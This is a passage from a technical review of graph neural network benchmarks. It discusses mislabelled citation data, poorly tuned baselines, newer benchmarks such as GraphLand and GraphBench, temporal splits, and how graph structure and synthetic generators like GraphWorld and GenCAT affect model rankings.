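For PubMed, Li and colleagues had better evidence, which did not depend on the program. Medical indexers assign subject terms to each paper, and the class labels come from those terms. Li and colleagues looked up the terms and found 1,256 papers with two of the relevant labels, 39 with three and 71 with none. Where a paper had several, the dataset's compilers had kept the first alphabetically, so a paper about both types of diabetes counts as type 1. At least 6.91 per cent of PubMed is therefore mislabelled or ambiguous.

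When Li and colleagues removed the papers with doubtful labels from the test set, the accuracy of a GCN-based model rose from 86.71 to 89.11 per cent, though the model was no better. If the test set had the same share of doubtful papers as the whole graph, the model's predictions had matched the recorded labels on only about 54 per cent of them. This 2.4-point rise is larger than most differences between GNNs on PubMed, but Li and colleagues report it for only one model. Removing the papers might raise every model's score by a similar amount, so it is unclear whether the order of models would change.

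### Weak baselines

A new method's score also has to be compared with something, usually the scores of existing methods, called baselines. The new method looks better if the baselines were run with poor settings. *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (Luo, Shi and Wu, 2024) tested how much this mattered for graph transformers, a newer family of models. In a graph transformer, a node can draw on any other node in the graph as well as its neighbours. Published results had put these models ahead of older GNNs.

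"Classic GNNs Are Strong Baselines" searched for better settings for three older models, the GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE. The search covered the learning rate, the width of the hidden layers, one to ten layers, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it relies less on any one of them. It also covered normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each layer on a similar scale, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The graph transformers used for comparison went through the same search, which also covered settings specific to them. One of the older models came first on 17 of the 18 datasets.

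| Dataset | GCN, earlier published score | GCN, retuned | Best retuned transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.60 | 85.10 | 84.82 |
| CiteSeer | 71.60 | 73.14 | 72.73 |
| PubMed | 78.80 | 81.12 | 80.60 |

On Cora, the best transformer's published score was 84.50, an apparent lead of 2.9 points over the GCN. Better settings raised the GCN's score by 3.5 points, more than the lead, but the transformer's by only 0.3. Dropout accounted for some of the GCN's gain, since the retuned GCN scored 83.46 on Cora without it. Normalisation and residual connections did not contribute, since the best GCN on all three citation networks used neither.

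The retuned GCN leads by only 0.28 to 0.52 points, on 1,000 test papers and a single split, with five runs per model. Luo and colleagues have good evidence that the transformers' advantage on these networks came from comparison with poorly tuned models, but very little that the GCN is better. Their result also depends on having plenty of validation labels. The standard split provides 500, over three times as many as Cora's training set and eight times as many as PubMed's. A user with only 60 labelled papers could not tune a model this way, and if they had 500 more, they would do better to train on most of them.

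The problem is common, as Ritzert showed by counting outdated scores. The shortfalls are often large. In 38.5 per cent of cases, the better score would have closed at least half of the gap between the method and the best known result on that dataset.

The overall figure of 67.1 per cent of papers makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because one outdated number in a large table is enough to count against a paper. Among individual results, the highest rate for any dataset was 29.6 per cent. Ritzert also compares each score with better ones from anywhere in the collection, and when many groups have tested the same method, the highest of their scores is partly luck. He does not correct for the number of comparisons. When a paper does not state its number of runs, however, he assumes four, and if there were actually more, this assumption makes a difference less likely to count as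 significant.

It is harder to decide which scores are comparable. Researchers have never agreed on one way to split these networks, as Hu and colleagues complained. A GCN's accuracy on Cora is 81.5 per cent with 140 training labels. Zou and colleagues report 86.4 per cent with 1,208 labels, and Delarue and colleagues report 88.2 per cent using their own repeated splits. None of these numbers is wrong, but in a table that mixed them, the lowest would look outdated even though the model is the same. Ritzert uses rules, outlier checks and manual exclusions to keep such results apart, but acknowledges that some may still be mixed together.

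### A clean benchmark can still be narrow

Researchers can fix all of these faults by removing duplicates, correcting labels, averaging over many splits and tuning every model with equal care. The scores would then be more trustworthy, but they would still measure the same thing. The refined Cora that Zou and colleagues built, for example, is still a network of 2,680 machine learning papers, with features taken from each paper's text and labels that give its subject.

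The experiments by Delarue and colleagues show that a narrow choice of graphs can mislead even when the evaluation is careful. They compared fifteen methods on thirteen graphs, using the same splits for every method. Each part of the graph served as the test set in turn, with three runs per split. Their own method is a logistic regression that uses a node's features and its row of the adjacency matrix, which lists its neighbours. It ranked tenth on both Cora and CiteSeer and fourth on PubMed.

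The logistic regression had the best average rank over all thirteen graphs, 3.23, just ahead of 3.38 for H2GCN, a GNN designed to cope with neighbours from different classes. It led only because H2GCN failed to finish within five hours on one graph and received a low rank for it. On the other twelve, H2GCN's average rank was 2.7, against 3.4 for the logistic regression. Still, the logistic regression came first or second on nine of the thirteen graphs, including the large citation network ogbn-arxiv. A researcher who had tested it only on Cora and CiteSeer would probably have abandoned it.

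## Applications, prediction tasks and change over time

The logistic regression that trailed on Cora and CiteSeer did well on most other graphs, so how well a method ranks depends on which applications a benchmark includes. An application is a kind of graph together with the property to predict, and domain coverage is the range of applications in a set of test datasets. Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed all represent the same application.

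A new dataset does not necessarily add a new application or prediction task. The ogbn-papers100M dataset tests whether a method can handle a very large graph, but the model still predicts a paper's subject. One graph can also supply several applications. Bazhenov and colleagues made three of GraphLand's fourteen datasets from a single graph of websites. In one, the model predicts a site's topic, in another whether the site is fraudulent, and in the third how many people visited it.

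How much a dataset adds also depends on how finely one divides applications. In another GraphLand dataset, the model predicts the category of products from the clothing company H&M, with edges between products that the same customers often buy. The two Amazon graphs from 2018 already had that task, so the dataset adds little as an application. But its features are new, and include a product's colour and the weekdays on which it sells, whereas the Amazon graphs use words from reviews.

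### What paper-subject classification leaves out

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve areas where people use GNNs, including social networks, traffic, power grids, fraud detection, drug discovery and climate. Sorting papers by subject is not one of the twelve. GraphLand covers several of these areas with fourteen datasets built from ten graphs.

| Nodes | Number of nodes | What an edge means | What the model predicts |
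|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 2.9 million | A user followed a link from one site to the other | Topic; fraud; number of visitors |
| Users of the social network Pokec | 1.6 million | One user marked the other as a friend | Home region |
| Twitch streamers | 168,100 | The two follow each other | Number of views |
| Users of an art platform | 50,400 | The two are friends | Number of views; explicit content |
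| Road segments in two cities (two graphs) | 57,100 and 142,300 | Traffic may pass from one segment to the other | Average speed |
| Reviewers of places | 148,800 | The two often review the same places | Fraudulent reviews |
| Workers on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka | 11,800 | The two worked on the same task | Whether a project banned the worker |
| Devices that display advertisements | 76,300 | The two often visit the same websites | Click-through rate |
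| H&M products | 46,500 | The same customers often buy both | Category; price |

Seven of the fourteen datasets have numerical targets, which the three citation networks lack. In the road datasets, a node is a stretch of road, and its features include its length, the coordinates of its ends, and whether it has a bus lane or a poor surface. The model predicts the average speed of traffic on it at a given time. An error of 2 kilometres an hour is better than an error of 30, whereas the predicted subject of a paper is either right or wrong.

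The classification tasks differ from Cora's too. Pokec has 183 regions, against Cora's seven subjects. In the website fraud task, only about seven sites in a thousand are fraudulent, so the model needs to rank those few near the top. With labels for half of the sites, the best GNN reached an average precision of 20.5 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for giving every site the same score. Fraudulent website owners also have a reason to make their sites look ordinary, while researchers rarely try to disguise a paper's subject.

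The edges are also less clear-cut than in citation networks, where each edge is a citation printed in a paper. The links between reviewers, devices and products depend on how often two of them have something in common, and whoever builds the dataset has to decide how often is enough.

Eight of GraphLand's fourteen datasets come from services of the Russian company Yandex, including its search engine, its maps and an art platform, so they partly reflect one company's users and records. None of the fourteen covers bank transactions, power grids or biology. Bazhenov and colleagues acknowledge that the collection includes only a small part of the situations where graphs are useful.

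### Molecules and the wider complaint about benchmarks

Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that graph learning will lose relevance unless its benchmarks improve. Their main example of a narrow domain is the two-dimensional molecular graph, which records the bonds between atoms but not the atoms' positions in space. They argue that these small graphs matter only in niche areas of chemistry and drug discovery. Many properties depend on a molecule's three-dimensional shape, and converting experimental or quantum-mechanical data into a flat graph takes time and often loses important information.

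They are especially critical of ZINC, a popular collection of small molecules. Its graphs give only atom and bond types, although standard software can easily supply more. They say standard chemistry tools can solve ZINC's tasks without a GNN. They also consider two molecule-generation datasets, QM9 and ZINC250K, solved, since most leading models score almost perfectly on them.

This complaint is compatible with the one about citation networks because the two concern different levels of prediction. Researchers have mostly used molecules for predicting properties of whole graphs and citation networks for predicting properties of nodes. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues mention both kinds of data when they say that many OGB datasets are far from transformative real-world applications. They add that researchers have prioritized OGB's larger and more useful datasets less, probably in part because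 elaborate models are hard to run on them.

They recommend problems that are naturally graphs, above all combinatorial optimisation, or finding the best of a huge but finite number of options, such as the shortest set of delivery routes. These problems have obvious uses, software can generate as many examples as researchers need, and a model trained on small problems can be tried on larger ones. Their other suggestions include recommender systems, social networks, power networks, relational databases and chip design. They put more weight on the importance of the applications than on their number, so a benchmark made up entirely of delivery problems could meet the demand for importance and still have narrow coverage.

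Other researchers have largely agreed with the complaint about benchmarks but are more positive about the field. *Community Takes on the Future of Graph Learning*, by Frasca, Graziani and colleagues, summarises a discussion among about 50 graph-learning researchers in February 2025. One of the most widely shared views was that the field should stop chasing scores on artificial benchmarks like ZINC. The participants also pointed to successes, including traffic prediction in Google Maps, recommendations at Pinterest and the discovery of new antibiotics. The summary is not a formal reply to the position paper or independent of it, since Frasca is an author of both and Bechler-Speicher contributed to the summary.

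Those successes are good evidence that GNNs are useful, but not that the usual benchmarks helped anyone choose the right GNN. Bahi concludes that the architectures at the top of public leaderboards are seldom deployed. If that is right, the benchmarks may favor the wrong qualities, although companies also have other reasons to prefer simpler models, such as lower running costs.

### From social networks to circuits and weather

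*GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents 38 datasets from seven areas and follows many of the position paper's recommendations. Ten of the position paper's twelve authors later helped to build it.

| Area | Datasets | Task | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social networks | 3 | Predict reactions to a user's future posts | Records from the social network Bluesky |
| Chip design | 1 | Generate a small circuit that computes a given logical function | Random functions |
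| Electronic circuits | 3 | Predict the voltage ratio and efficiency of a power converter | Random circuits and a simulator |
| SAT solving | 3 | Predict how long programs take to solve a logical formula, or which is fastest | Competition problems and generated formulas |
| Combinatorial optimisation | 6 | Solve three hard problems on graphs, or predict the value of the best solution | Random graphs |
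| Algorithmic reasoning | 21 | Reproduce the output of seven classic graph algorithms | Random graphs |
| Weather | 1 | Predict the state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead | Historical weather data |

The 38 datasets are less varied than they appear, because more than half are algorithmic reasoning tasks, with seven algorithms at three levels of difficulty each. Only ten of the 38 involve predicting a property of every node: the three social networks, the weather data and six of the algorithmic tasks.

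In 31 of the datasets, software generated all the graphs. Researchers disagree about whether this is a weakness. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues count the ease of generating data as an advantage of combinatorial optimisation. Bazhenov and colleagues prefer real data wherever possible, because it gives an unbiased estimate of how a model would perform in practice. Both have a point, depending on the claim being tested. Generated graphs work well for testing whether a model can carry out an algorithm on graphs larger than those it trained on, but they are weak evidence about a social network, because whoever wrote the generator decided what the graphs would look like.

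The Bluesky datasets are the closest to Cora in form. Each node is a user, and in one dataset an edge leads from each user to anyone whose posts they have quoted. The other two datasets use replies and reposts instead. A language model turns each user's posts into a list of numbers, which serves as the node's features. The task is to predict the median number of likes, replies and reposts that the user's later posts receive. In the test set, the graph contains interactions up to 20 February 2024, and the targets come from the following four weeks.

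Edges helped only modestly on this task. On the graph of quotes, an MLP had an R-squared of 0.145 for likes, and the best GNN reached 0.168. Most of the variation in likes remained unexplained, perhaps because likes depend on events that a user's past posts and contacts don't reveal. The application is new, but the features still come from text, as in Cora.

The weather dataset differs from Cora in almost every respect. Its nodes are the points of a 64-by-32 grid covering the globe, and their features include temperature, humidity and wind at several heights. The model receives two earlier states of the atmosphere and predicts how it will change. For temperature near the ground, Stoll and colleagues measured a squared error of 0.84 with a graph transformer, against 7.12 for assuming that nothing changes. GraphCast, a specialised forecasting model, had an error of 0.07. Its lead is unsurprising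 because it is more elaborate and was trained for longer on more detailed data, but the gap shows how far a general-purpose baseline can be from the best available system.

### Random, temporal and inductive tests

Many of these applications involve predictions about nodes that appear later than the labelled ones. To measure how much this matters, Bazhenov and colleagues ran the same models with a random split, a temporal split in the transductive setting, and the same temporal split in the inductive setting. All three use half of the nodes for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing. Comparing the first two gives the effect of time, and comparing the last two gives the effect of training without the test nodes. To their knowledge, nobody had previously made either comparison for GNNs while holding the rest of the split constant. They used ten datasets, excluding road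 networks, which change too little for a split by date to be useful, and two other datasets that lacked some of the necessary dates.

The table gives the results for their graph transformer. Unlike the ones in the previous section, it lets each node use information only from its neighbours. The constant columns show the best score from giving every node the same answer. All scores are percentages, with R-squared multiplied by 100.

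| Task | Measure | Constant, random | Constant, by date | Random | Temporal | Inductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec region | Accuracy | 3.8 | 3.0 | 50.1 | 25.1 | 17.2 |
| H&M category | Accuracy | 19.5 | 19.6 | 79.3 | 63.3 | 59.5 |
| Website topic | Accuracy | 28.4 | 23.3 | 50.6 | 39.2 | 38.8 |
| Toloka bans | Average precision | 21.8 | 8.6 | 60.3 | 34.2 | 22.9 |
| Explicit art | Average precision | 10.0 | 7.8 | 49.3 | 40.1 | 40.3 |
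| Website fraud | Average precision | 0.7 | 0.2 | 19.7 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| H&M price | R-squared | 0.0 | −2.9 | 80.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| Click-through rate | R-squared | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.4 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Twitch views | R-squared | 0.0 | −22.3 | 75.6 | 65.8 | 60.7 |
| Art platform views | R-squared | 0.0 | −9.3 | 59.0 | 51.7 | 52.3 |

Accuracy falls most on Pokec (the pokec-regions dataset), from 50.1 per cent to 25.1 and then to 17.2. Always guessing the same region does almost equally poorly in every setting, so changes in how common the regions are explain little of the drop. A company that relied on the random split would expect nearly three times the accuracy it would get on users who joined after training. The GCN was even less accurate, falling from 35.1 per cent to 11.9 and then 6.9. The experiment does not identify the cause, because the features, labels and links of newer users may all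 differ from those of older ones.

The fall on the Toloka data (tolokers-2) is harder to interpret, because average precision depends on how common the positive cases are. Banned workers make up 21.8 per cent of the random test set but only 8.6 per cent of the later one. A model might flag 60 per cent of banned workers and 10 per cent of the others in both sets. Among 1,000 workers from the random set, it would flag 131 of the 218 banned workers and 78 of the other 782, so 63 per cent of its flags would be correct. Among 1,000 workers from the later set, it would flag 52 of 86 and 91 of 914, so only 36 per cent would be correct, even though the model distinguishes banned workers from the others equally well in both sets.

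The observed drop from 60.3 to 34.2 could therefore come largely from the rarity of bans among newer workers. That rarity cannot explain the further drop to 22.9, since the temporal and inductive settings share a test set. But results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points in the inductive setting, and GraphSAGE's average rose from 17.1 to 30.9. The same caution applies to website fraud, where the share of positive cases falls by more than three quarters.

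Click-through rate (the dataset avazu-ctr) is an exception, since the transformer and the other three GNNs all scored higher on later devices than on random ones. Bazhenov and colleagues describe it as the one dataset on which a temporal split is not harder, but this is true only of models that use the edges. The MLP, which does not use them, fell from 28.0 to 20.4. In predicting the number of views on the art platform, the MLP instead rose from 36.1 to 42.2, while every GNN declined. Time can evidently change how useful the edges are as well as how hard the task is.

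Training without the test nodes usually lowered performance less than moving from a random to a temporal split, and on the art platform it didn't lower the transformer's performance at all. Where excluding them causes a large drop, as on Pokec, Bazhenov and colleagues recommend retraining often, so that the model has seen the newer part of the graph. Retraining reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the labels still come from older nodes.

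Random splits inflated most scores but seldom made a clearly worse GNN look best. On seven of the ten datasets, the same GNN led the other three under both random and temporal splits. The leader changed on website topics and website fraud, but the top two were practically level. The change was clear only on the Toloka data, where GAT led on the random split and the GCN led on the temporal one. The best choice among these four models depended more on the application than on the type of split.

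### How the order of models changes with the task

Shchur and colleagues found that the GCN and GAT performed almost equally well on the standard citation networks. The two models differ more on GraphLand. With random splits, GAT beat the GCN by 11.6 points on Pokec, while the GCN beat GAT by 2.0 points on art platform views and 1.1 on Twitch views. GAT and the transformer, which both learn how to weight neighbours, outperformed the GCN and GraphSAGE on most datasets. A benchmark of only citation networks would give little sign of this advantage or of the tasks on which it disappears.

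GraphBench compares kinds of model that differ more, because its graph transformer, unlike GraphLand's, is not limited to neighbours. Its main message-passing model is the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums the representations of a node's neighbours and passes the result through a small MLP. Stoll and colleagues also tested GIN+ and GCN+, which add components such as residual connections to GIN and the GCN.

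One task is to predict the behaviour of power converters, which change one voltage into another. The nodes are capacitors, inductors, switches and the three external terminals, and the edges are electrical connections. A simulator provides the true values. The measure is relative squared error (one minus R-squared), so lower is better, and always predicting the mean gives a score of 1.

| Target and number of components | Graph transformer | GIN | GIN+ | GCN+ |
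|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, 5 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Efficiency, 7 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Efficiency, 10 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Voltage ratio, 5 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Voltage ratio, 7 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Voltage ratio, 10 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The transformer led on circuits with seven and ten components, while GIN+ and GCN+ led on the smallest ones. The transformer may do better on larger circuits because it can connect distant components directly. But there were also far fewer large circuits, 6,000 with ten components against 73,000 with five, so the number of examples changed along with circuit size. The transformer's lead over GIN in predicting the efficiency of ten-component circuits is also uncertain, because GIN's error varied by 0.13 between runs.

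The transformer did badly on another task, predicting the size of a graph's maximum independent set. An independent set is a group of nodes with no edges between them. If the nodes are radio transmitters and edges join those that interfere with each other, the maximum independent set is the largest group that can broadcast at once. The table gives the average error on three kinds of random graph: RB graphs, built from groups of fully connected nodes; Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge; and Barabási–Albert graphs, in which each new node attaches to two existing ones.

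| Graphs | Graph transformer | GIN | MLP | GIN+ | GCN+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RB, small | 4.11 | 0.49 | 1.58 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| RB, large | 0.92 | 2.13 | 1.44 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Erdős–Rényi, small | 6.49 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Erdős–Rényi, large | 9.64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Barabási–Albert, small | 3.48 | 0.29 | 2.83 | 0.0006 | 0.0009 |
| Barabási–Albert, large | 1.83 | 0.11 | 3.38 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

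GIN beat the transformer on every dataset except large RB graphs, and the transformer lost to an MLP on four of the six. Stoll and colleagues suspect that the transformer was hard to train. Its results on large Erdős–Rényi graphs support this, since its error had a standard deviation of 15.3 over three runs, which suggests that at least one run failed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that transformers are unsuited to this kind of problem.

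GIN+ and GCN+ had far smaller errors than either. On small RB graphs, GIN+ was more than 20 times as accurate as GIN, although on the larger circuits the same additions brought little or no benefit. A gap that large between two versions of one network is suspicious. Stoll and colleagues may have trained the plain version poorly or measured error on different scales in the two sets of runs. They also say they did not search extensively for good settings for most of their baselines, so weak baselines may be as much of a problem here as on citation networks.

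No model is best overall on the algorithmic tasks either. Models are trained on graphs of 16 nodes and tested mostly on graphs of 128. At the easiest level, the transformer beat GIN at finding the largest fully connected group of nodes, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 0.54 against 0.46. GIN was better at finding bridges, the edges whose removal would split the graph, scoring 0.98 against 0.93. In predicting the maximum flow through a network, GIN had the lower error at the easiest level and the transformer had the lower error at the other two.

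These results show that the order of the same models can reverse between applications, and sometimes even between sizes of the same problem. They don't directly test whether a ranking on Cora holds for other applications. GraphBench includes no citation networks, and its circuit and independent set tasks require the model to predict one value for a whole graph, while on Cora it predicts a label for each paper. Measuring how well Cora predicts performance elsewhere would require tuning one set of models equally carefully on Cora and on these tasks, then comparing the rankings.

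## Graph structure: degree, distance and clustering

GraphBench and GraphLand show that model rankings change between applications. They don't show why, since their graphs differ in structure as well as subject. Structure directly affects a GNN, whose output depends on how many neighbours each node has and how far away the useful nodes are. Citation networks cover only a small part of the range of structures found in real graphs.

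### What each measure changes for message passing

A node's degree is its number of links, and the average degree of a graph is twice its number of edges divided by its number of nodes. In a GCN, the higher a node's degree, the more a layer dilutes the node's own features. If a node and all its neighbours have d links each, each of them contributes 1/(d + 1) of the node's new representation. The node's own features therefore get a fifth of the weight for a paper with four links and 1/462 for a product with 461. GraphSAGE avoids this by processing a node's own features separately, and an attention model such as GAT can learn to give most neighbours little weight.

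The distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. Average distance is the mean over all pairs of nodes, and the diameter is the largest distance between any pair. Each layer of a model passes information along one edge, so the average distance indicates how many layers are needed to connect a typical pair, and the diameter indicates how many are needed to connect the most distant pair. These measures apply only to nodes connected by a path. *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (2019) counts 78 components in Cora and 438 in CiteSeer, and no number of layers can carry information from one component to another.

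Clustering is the tendency of a node's neighbours to be linked to each other. A node's local clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked. When clustering is high, each added layer of a graph neural network reaches fewer new nodes. Suppose a node has ten neighbours with ten links each. If none of these neighbours are linked to each other, a second layer can bring in up to 90 new nodes. With a local clustering coefficient of 0.7, most of those links lead back to the same ten neighbours, and the second layer adds at most 27.

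Two measures summarise clustering for a whole graph. The average local coefficient gives every node equal weight. The global coefficient is the share of all pairs of adjacent edges that belong to triangles. A node with two neighbours supplies one pair and a hub with 1,000 neighbours supplies 499,500, so a few hubs can determine the global coefficient. GraphLand's graph of websites has an average local clustering of 0.33 and a global clustering of 0.00.

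Degree assortativity is the correlation between the degrees of linked nodes. It is positive if well-connected nodes tend to link to each other, and negative if they mostly link to nodes with few connections. It affects a GCN because its layers divide each contribution by √(d_i d_j). For a node of degree 4 (self-loop included) next to a hub of degree 400, the divisor is 4 for the node's own features and 40 for the hub's, so the hub's features get a tenth of the weight. When linked nodes have similar degrees, the divisors are nearly equal and the layer comes close to a plain average.

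### Citation networks and GraphLand's extremes

The table's values for the two citation networks come from *Towards Quantifying Long-Range Interactions in Graph Machine Learning* (Liang, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2025), and the other values come from Bazhenov and colleagues.

| Graph | Average degree | Diameter | Average local clustering | Global clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.9 | 19 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
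| ogbn-arxiv | 13.7 | 25 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| H&M products | 460.9 | 13 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Advertising devices | 288.0 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Pokec users | 27.3 | 14 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Websites | 8.6 | 36 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Larger road network | 3.3 | 553 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The other two standard networks are about as sparse as Cora. PubMed has an average degree of 4.5, according to *Classification of vertices on social networks by multiple approaches* (2023), though its clustering coefficient is only 0.06. The counts in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) give CiteSeer an average degree of about 2.7.

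The H&M graph, which underlies the hm-categories dataset, is at the dense extreme. The average distance between two products is 2.45, so a three-layer model can connect most pairs. Products have hundreds of neighbours on average, although half have 45 or fewer, and the model needs a way to choose among them. Bazhenov and colleagues suggest that such graphs may show the value of attention. With labels for a tenth of the products, GAT classified 68.0 per cent correctly and the GCN 61.7, a much wider gap than Shchur and colleagues found between the two on Cora. But degree can't be the whole explanation, because GAT's lead was wider still on Pokec, which has 27 links per user, and the GCN was ahead on Twitch, which has 81.

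The larger road network (city-roads-L) is the opposite extreme. Two road segments are 194 steps apart on average and 553 at most. Bazhenov and colleagues gave all their GNNs three layers, which cover 1.5 per cent of a path of average length and 0.5 per cent of the longest. On Cora, three layers cover 16 per cent of the longest path. Three layers also reach very few of the road network's 142,300 segments. In a square grid, three steps lead to 24 other nodes, and the road network has slightly fewer links per node than such a grid.

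Even on a graph with a long diameter, however, the task may not need distant information. The speed of traffic on a street may depend mainly on that street and the next few junctions. An MLP reached an R-squared of 46.5 per cent on this network. Adding the mean, minimum and maximum of each feature among direct neighbours raised it to 50.9, and the three-layer GNNs scored between 52.4 and 53.4. The first hop thus improved the score more than the next two did. Every GNN had the same depth, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model with 20 or 50 layers would have done better.

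### GraphWorld

Testing how structure affects the ranking of models requires far more labelled graphs than anyone has collected, so Palowitch, Tsitsulin and colleagues (2022) generated graphs in *GraphWorld*. They worked at Google, where engineers apply GNNs to data quite unlike the academic benchmarks. They first showed how narrow the usual choice of graphs is by plotting the Open Graph Benchmark against the Network Repository, a large open collection. The benchmark graphs did not match the wider collection in clustering or in how unequally links are spread over nodes. Most graphs in the repository have no labels, so researchers can't use them directly to test node classification.

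GraphWorld makes a labelled dataset and tests the models on it in these steps:

1. Draw the properties of the dataset at random from set ranges. They include the number of nodes (128 to 512), the average degree (1 to 20) and the number of classes (2 to 6).
2. Assign each node to a class, then draw the edges from a stochastic block model. This is a random graph in which two nodes of the same class have an edge with probability p and two nodes of different classes with a lower or equal probability q. The ratio p/q ranges from 1 to 10. A correction gives some nodes more links than others.
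3. Draw the features. Each class has a centre, itself drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and each node's features scatter normally around the centre of its class. The further apart the centres, the easier it is to classify nodes without the edges.
4. Train each model on five nodes per class, use another five per class for tuning, and test on the rest. The measure is ROC-AUC, the chance that a model scores a random member of a class above a random non-member. Guessing gives 50 per cent.
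5. Rank the 13 models: eleven GNNs, an MLP, and a version of PageRank that uses only the edges and the known labels.

The mean reciprocal rank summarizes a model's ranks across many graphs. A model scores 1 for coming first on a graph, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and these scores are averaged. A model that came first, second and fourth on three graphs would have a mean reciprocal rank of (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58.

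Palowitch and colleagues chose the models' settings in three ways. In the first run, on a million graphs, they chose every model's settings at random. They then picked the settings with the best average score for each model and used them on 700,000 new graphs. In the third run, they tried 100 settings for each model on every graph, which limited them to 7,000 graphs. The node classification experiments cost less than 120 dollars and needed no graphics cards.

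Palowitch and colleagues then plotted the ranks of three GNNs against average degree and edge homophily, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. The ranks shifted sharply where homophily was near 0.5 and where average degree was low. Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and two OGB graphs mostly fell outside these regions. They conclude that the standard datasets cannot produce rankings that generalise, and that the field risks fitting its models to a handful of graphs.

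In a separate experiment, models had to count a small pattern, a triangle with one extra edge attached, in random graphs of 5 to 30 nodes. Error was scaled so that always guessing the mean gives about 1. GIN's error was 0.21, that of a linear regression using only edge density was 0.52, and the other ten GNNs had errors between 0.97 and 1.02. All nodes had the same single feature, so averaging over neighbours reveals little about the structure, while GIN's sums at least reflect how many neighbours there are. GIN was among the weakest models at node classification, so a benchmark of that task alone would not show its advantage in counting.

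### How much the artificial graphs prove

The plotted ranks come from the second run, in which each model kept the same settings on every graph. Comparing average scores in the second and third runs shows how much fixing the settings matters.

| Model | Same settings for all graphs | Settings tuned for each graph |
|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 74.2 | 79.2 |
| SuperGAT | 71.6 | 81.3 |
| FiLM | 71.5 | 72.0 |
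| MLP | 71.5 | 70.9 |
| GCN | 71.3 | 81.5 |
| GAT | 70.4 | 80.3 |

The GCN ranked eighth of the 13 models with shared settings, no better than an MLP, but first when settings were tuned for each graph. APPNP, a GNN that spreads information by a form of PageRank, fell from first to fifth with tuning. The graphs in the two runs seem to have been about equally hard, since the MLP and FiLM scored nearly the same in both. Some of the plotted shifts may therefore show where the shared settings stop working, and a user who tunes the models would see a different order.

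The sampling may also partly explain where the shifts occur. In the second run, Palowitch and colleagues varied one property at a time and held the rest at default values, including five classes, a p/q ratio of 3.98 and an average degree of 1.75. With five equally large classes, the expected homophily is (p/q)/(p/q + 4), which is almost exactly 0.5 at the default ratio. So homophily stayed near 0.5 when they varied the degree, and the average degree stayed near 1.75 when they varied p/q. Cora has an average degree of 3.9 and a homophily of about 0.8. This design would produce few graphs with that combination, if any, which weakens the claim that rankings are stable around the standard datasets.

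The three citation networks are near the low-degree region. Their average degrees lie between 2.7 and 4.5, while GraphWorld's range runs from 1 to 20. If they avoid the sharp shifts, their homophily is the main reason.

The generator also leaves out much of what real graphs contain. It draws each edge independently once the classes and expected degrees are fixed, so triangles form mostly by chance. In a plain random graph with GraphWorld's default of 343 nodes and Cora's average degree, two neighbours of a node would be linked about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent in Cora. The generated features depend only on a node's class, whereas a paper's words also resemble those of the papers it cites for reasons unrelated to its label. Palowitch and colleagues found that the number of nodes had a negligible effect on scores, and argued from this for testing new models on small graphs.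 But their largest graph had 512 nodes, so the result is weak evidence about graphs as large as GraphLand's network of 2.9 million websites. GraphWorld also provides five training labels per class, a quarter of the number in the standard Cora split.

GraphWorld shows that the ranking of these models can change with graph structure even when the application is held constant. No comparison of Cora with a road network could show this, because the application changes too. It is much less certain which graph structures change the ranking.

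### Changing one property of Cora

Maekawa, Noda and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Real-world Benchmark Datasets*, used a different generator, GenCAT, which can copy a real graph and then change it. They measured Cora's node and edge counts, its class sizes, how often each class links to each other class, and how each of the 1,433 features relates to the classes. GenCAT then generated graphs that kept these values except for the property under study. They trained 16 GNNs and an MLP on 60 per cent of the nodes and tuned their settings for each condition. Each result is the average of nine runs, three on each of three generated graphs. This design avoids several of GraphWorld's weaknesses, but it covers only variations on one citation network.

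One experiment varied the sizes of the seven classes. The largest class contained a share α of all nodes, the next contained the same share of the remainder, and so on, with α set to 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The measure was macro F1, which weights all classes equally. When the classes were the same size, the best model was GPRGNN, a recent method that learns how much to use information from each distance. In all four unbalanced conditions, SGC, the simplest of the GNNs, beat the more complicated ones. SGC is a GCN without the non-linear functions. Maekawa and colleagues attribute its advantage to complicated models overfitting to the large classes.

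The result for the most extreme condition, α = 0.7, needs caution because the two smallest classes would have about five and two of the 2,708 nodes. A class with two nodes cannot appear in all of the training, validation and test sets, yet it counts for a seventh of the score if it appears at all. The result at 0.4 is more reliable because the smallest class would still have more than 80 nodes.

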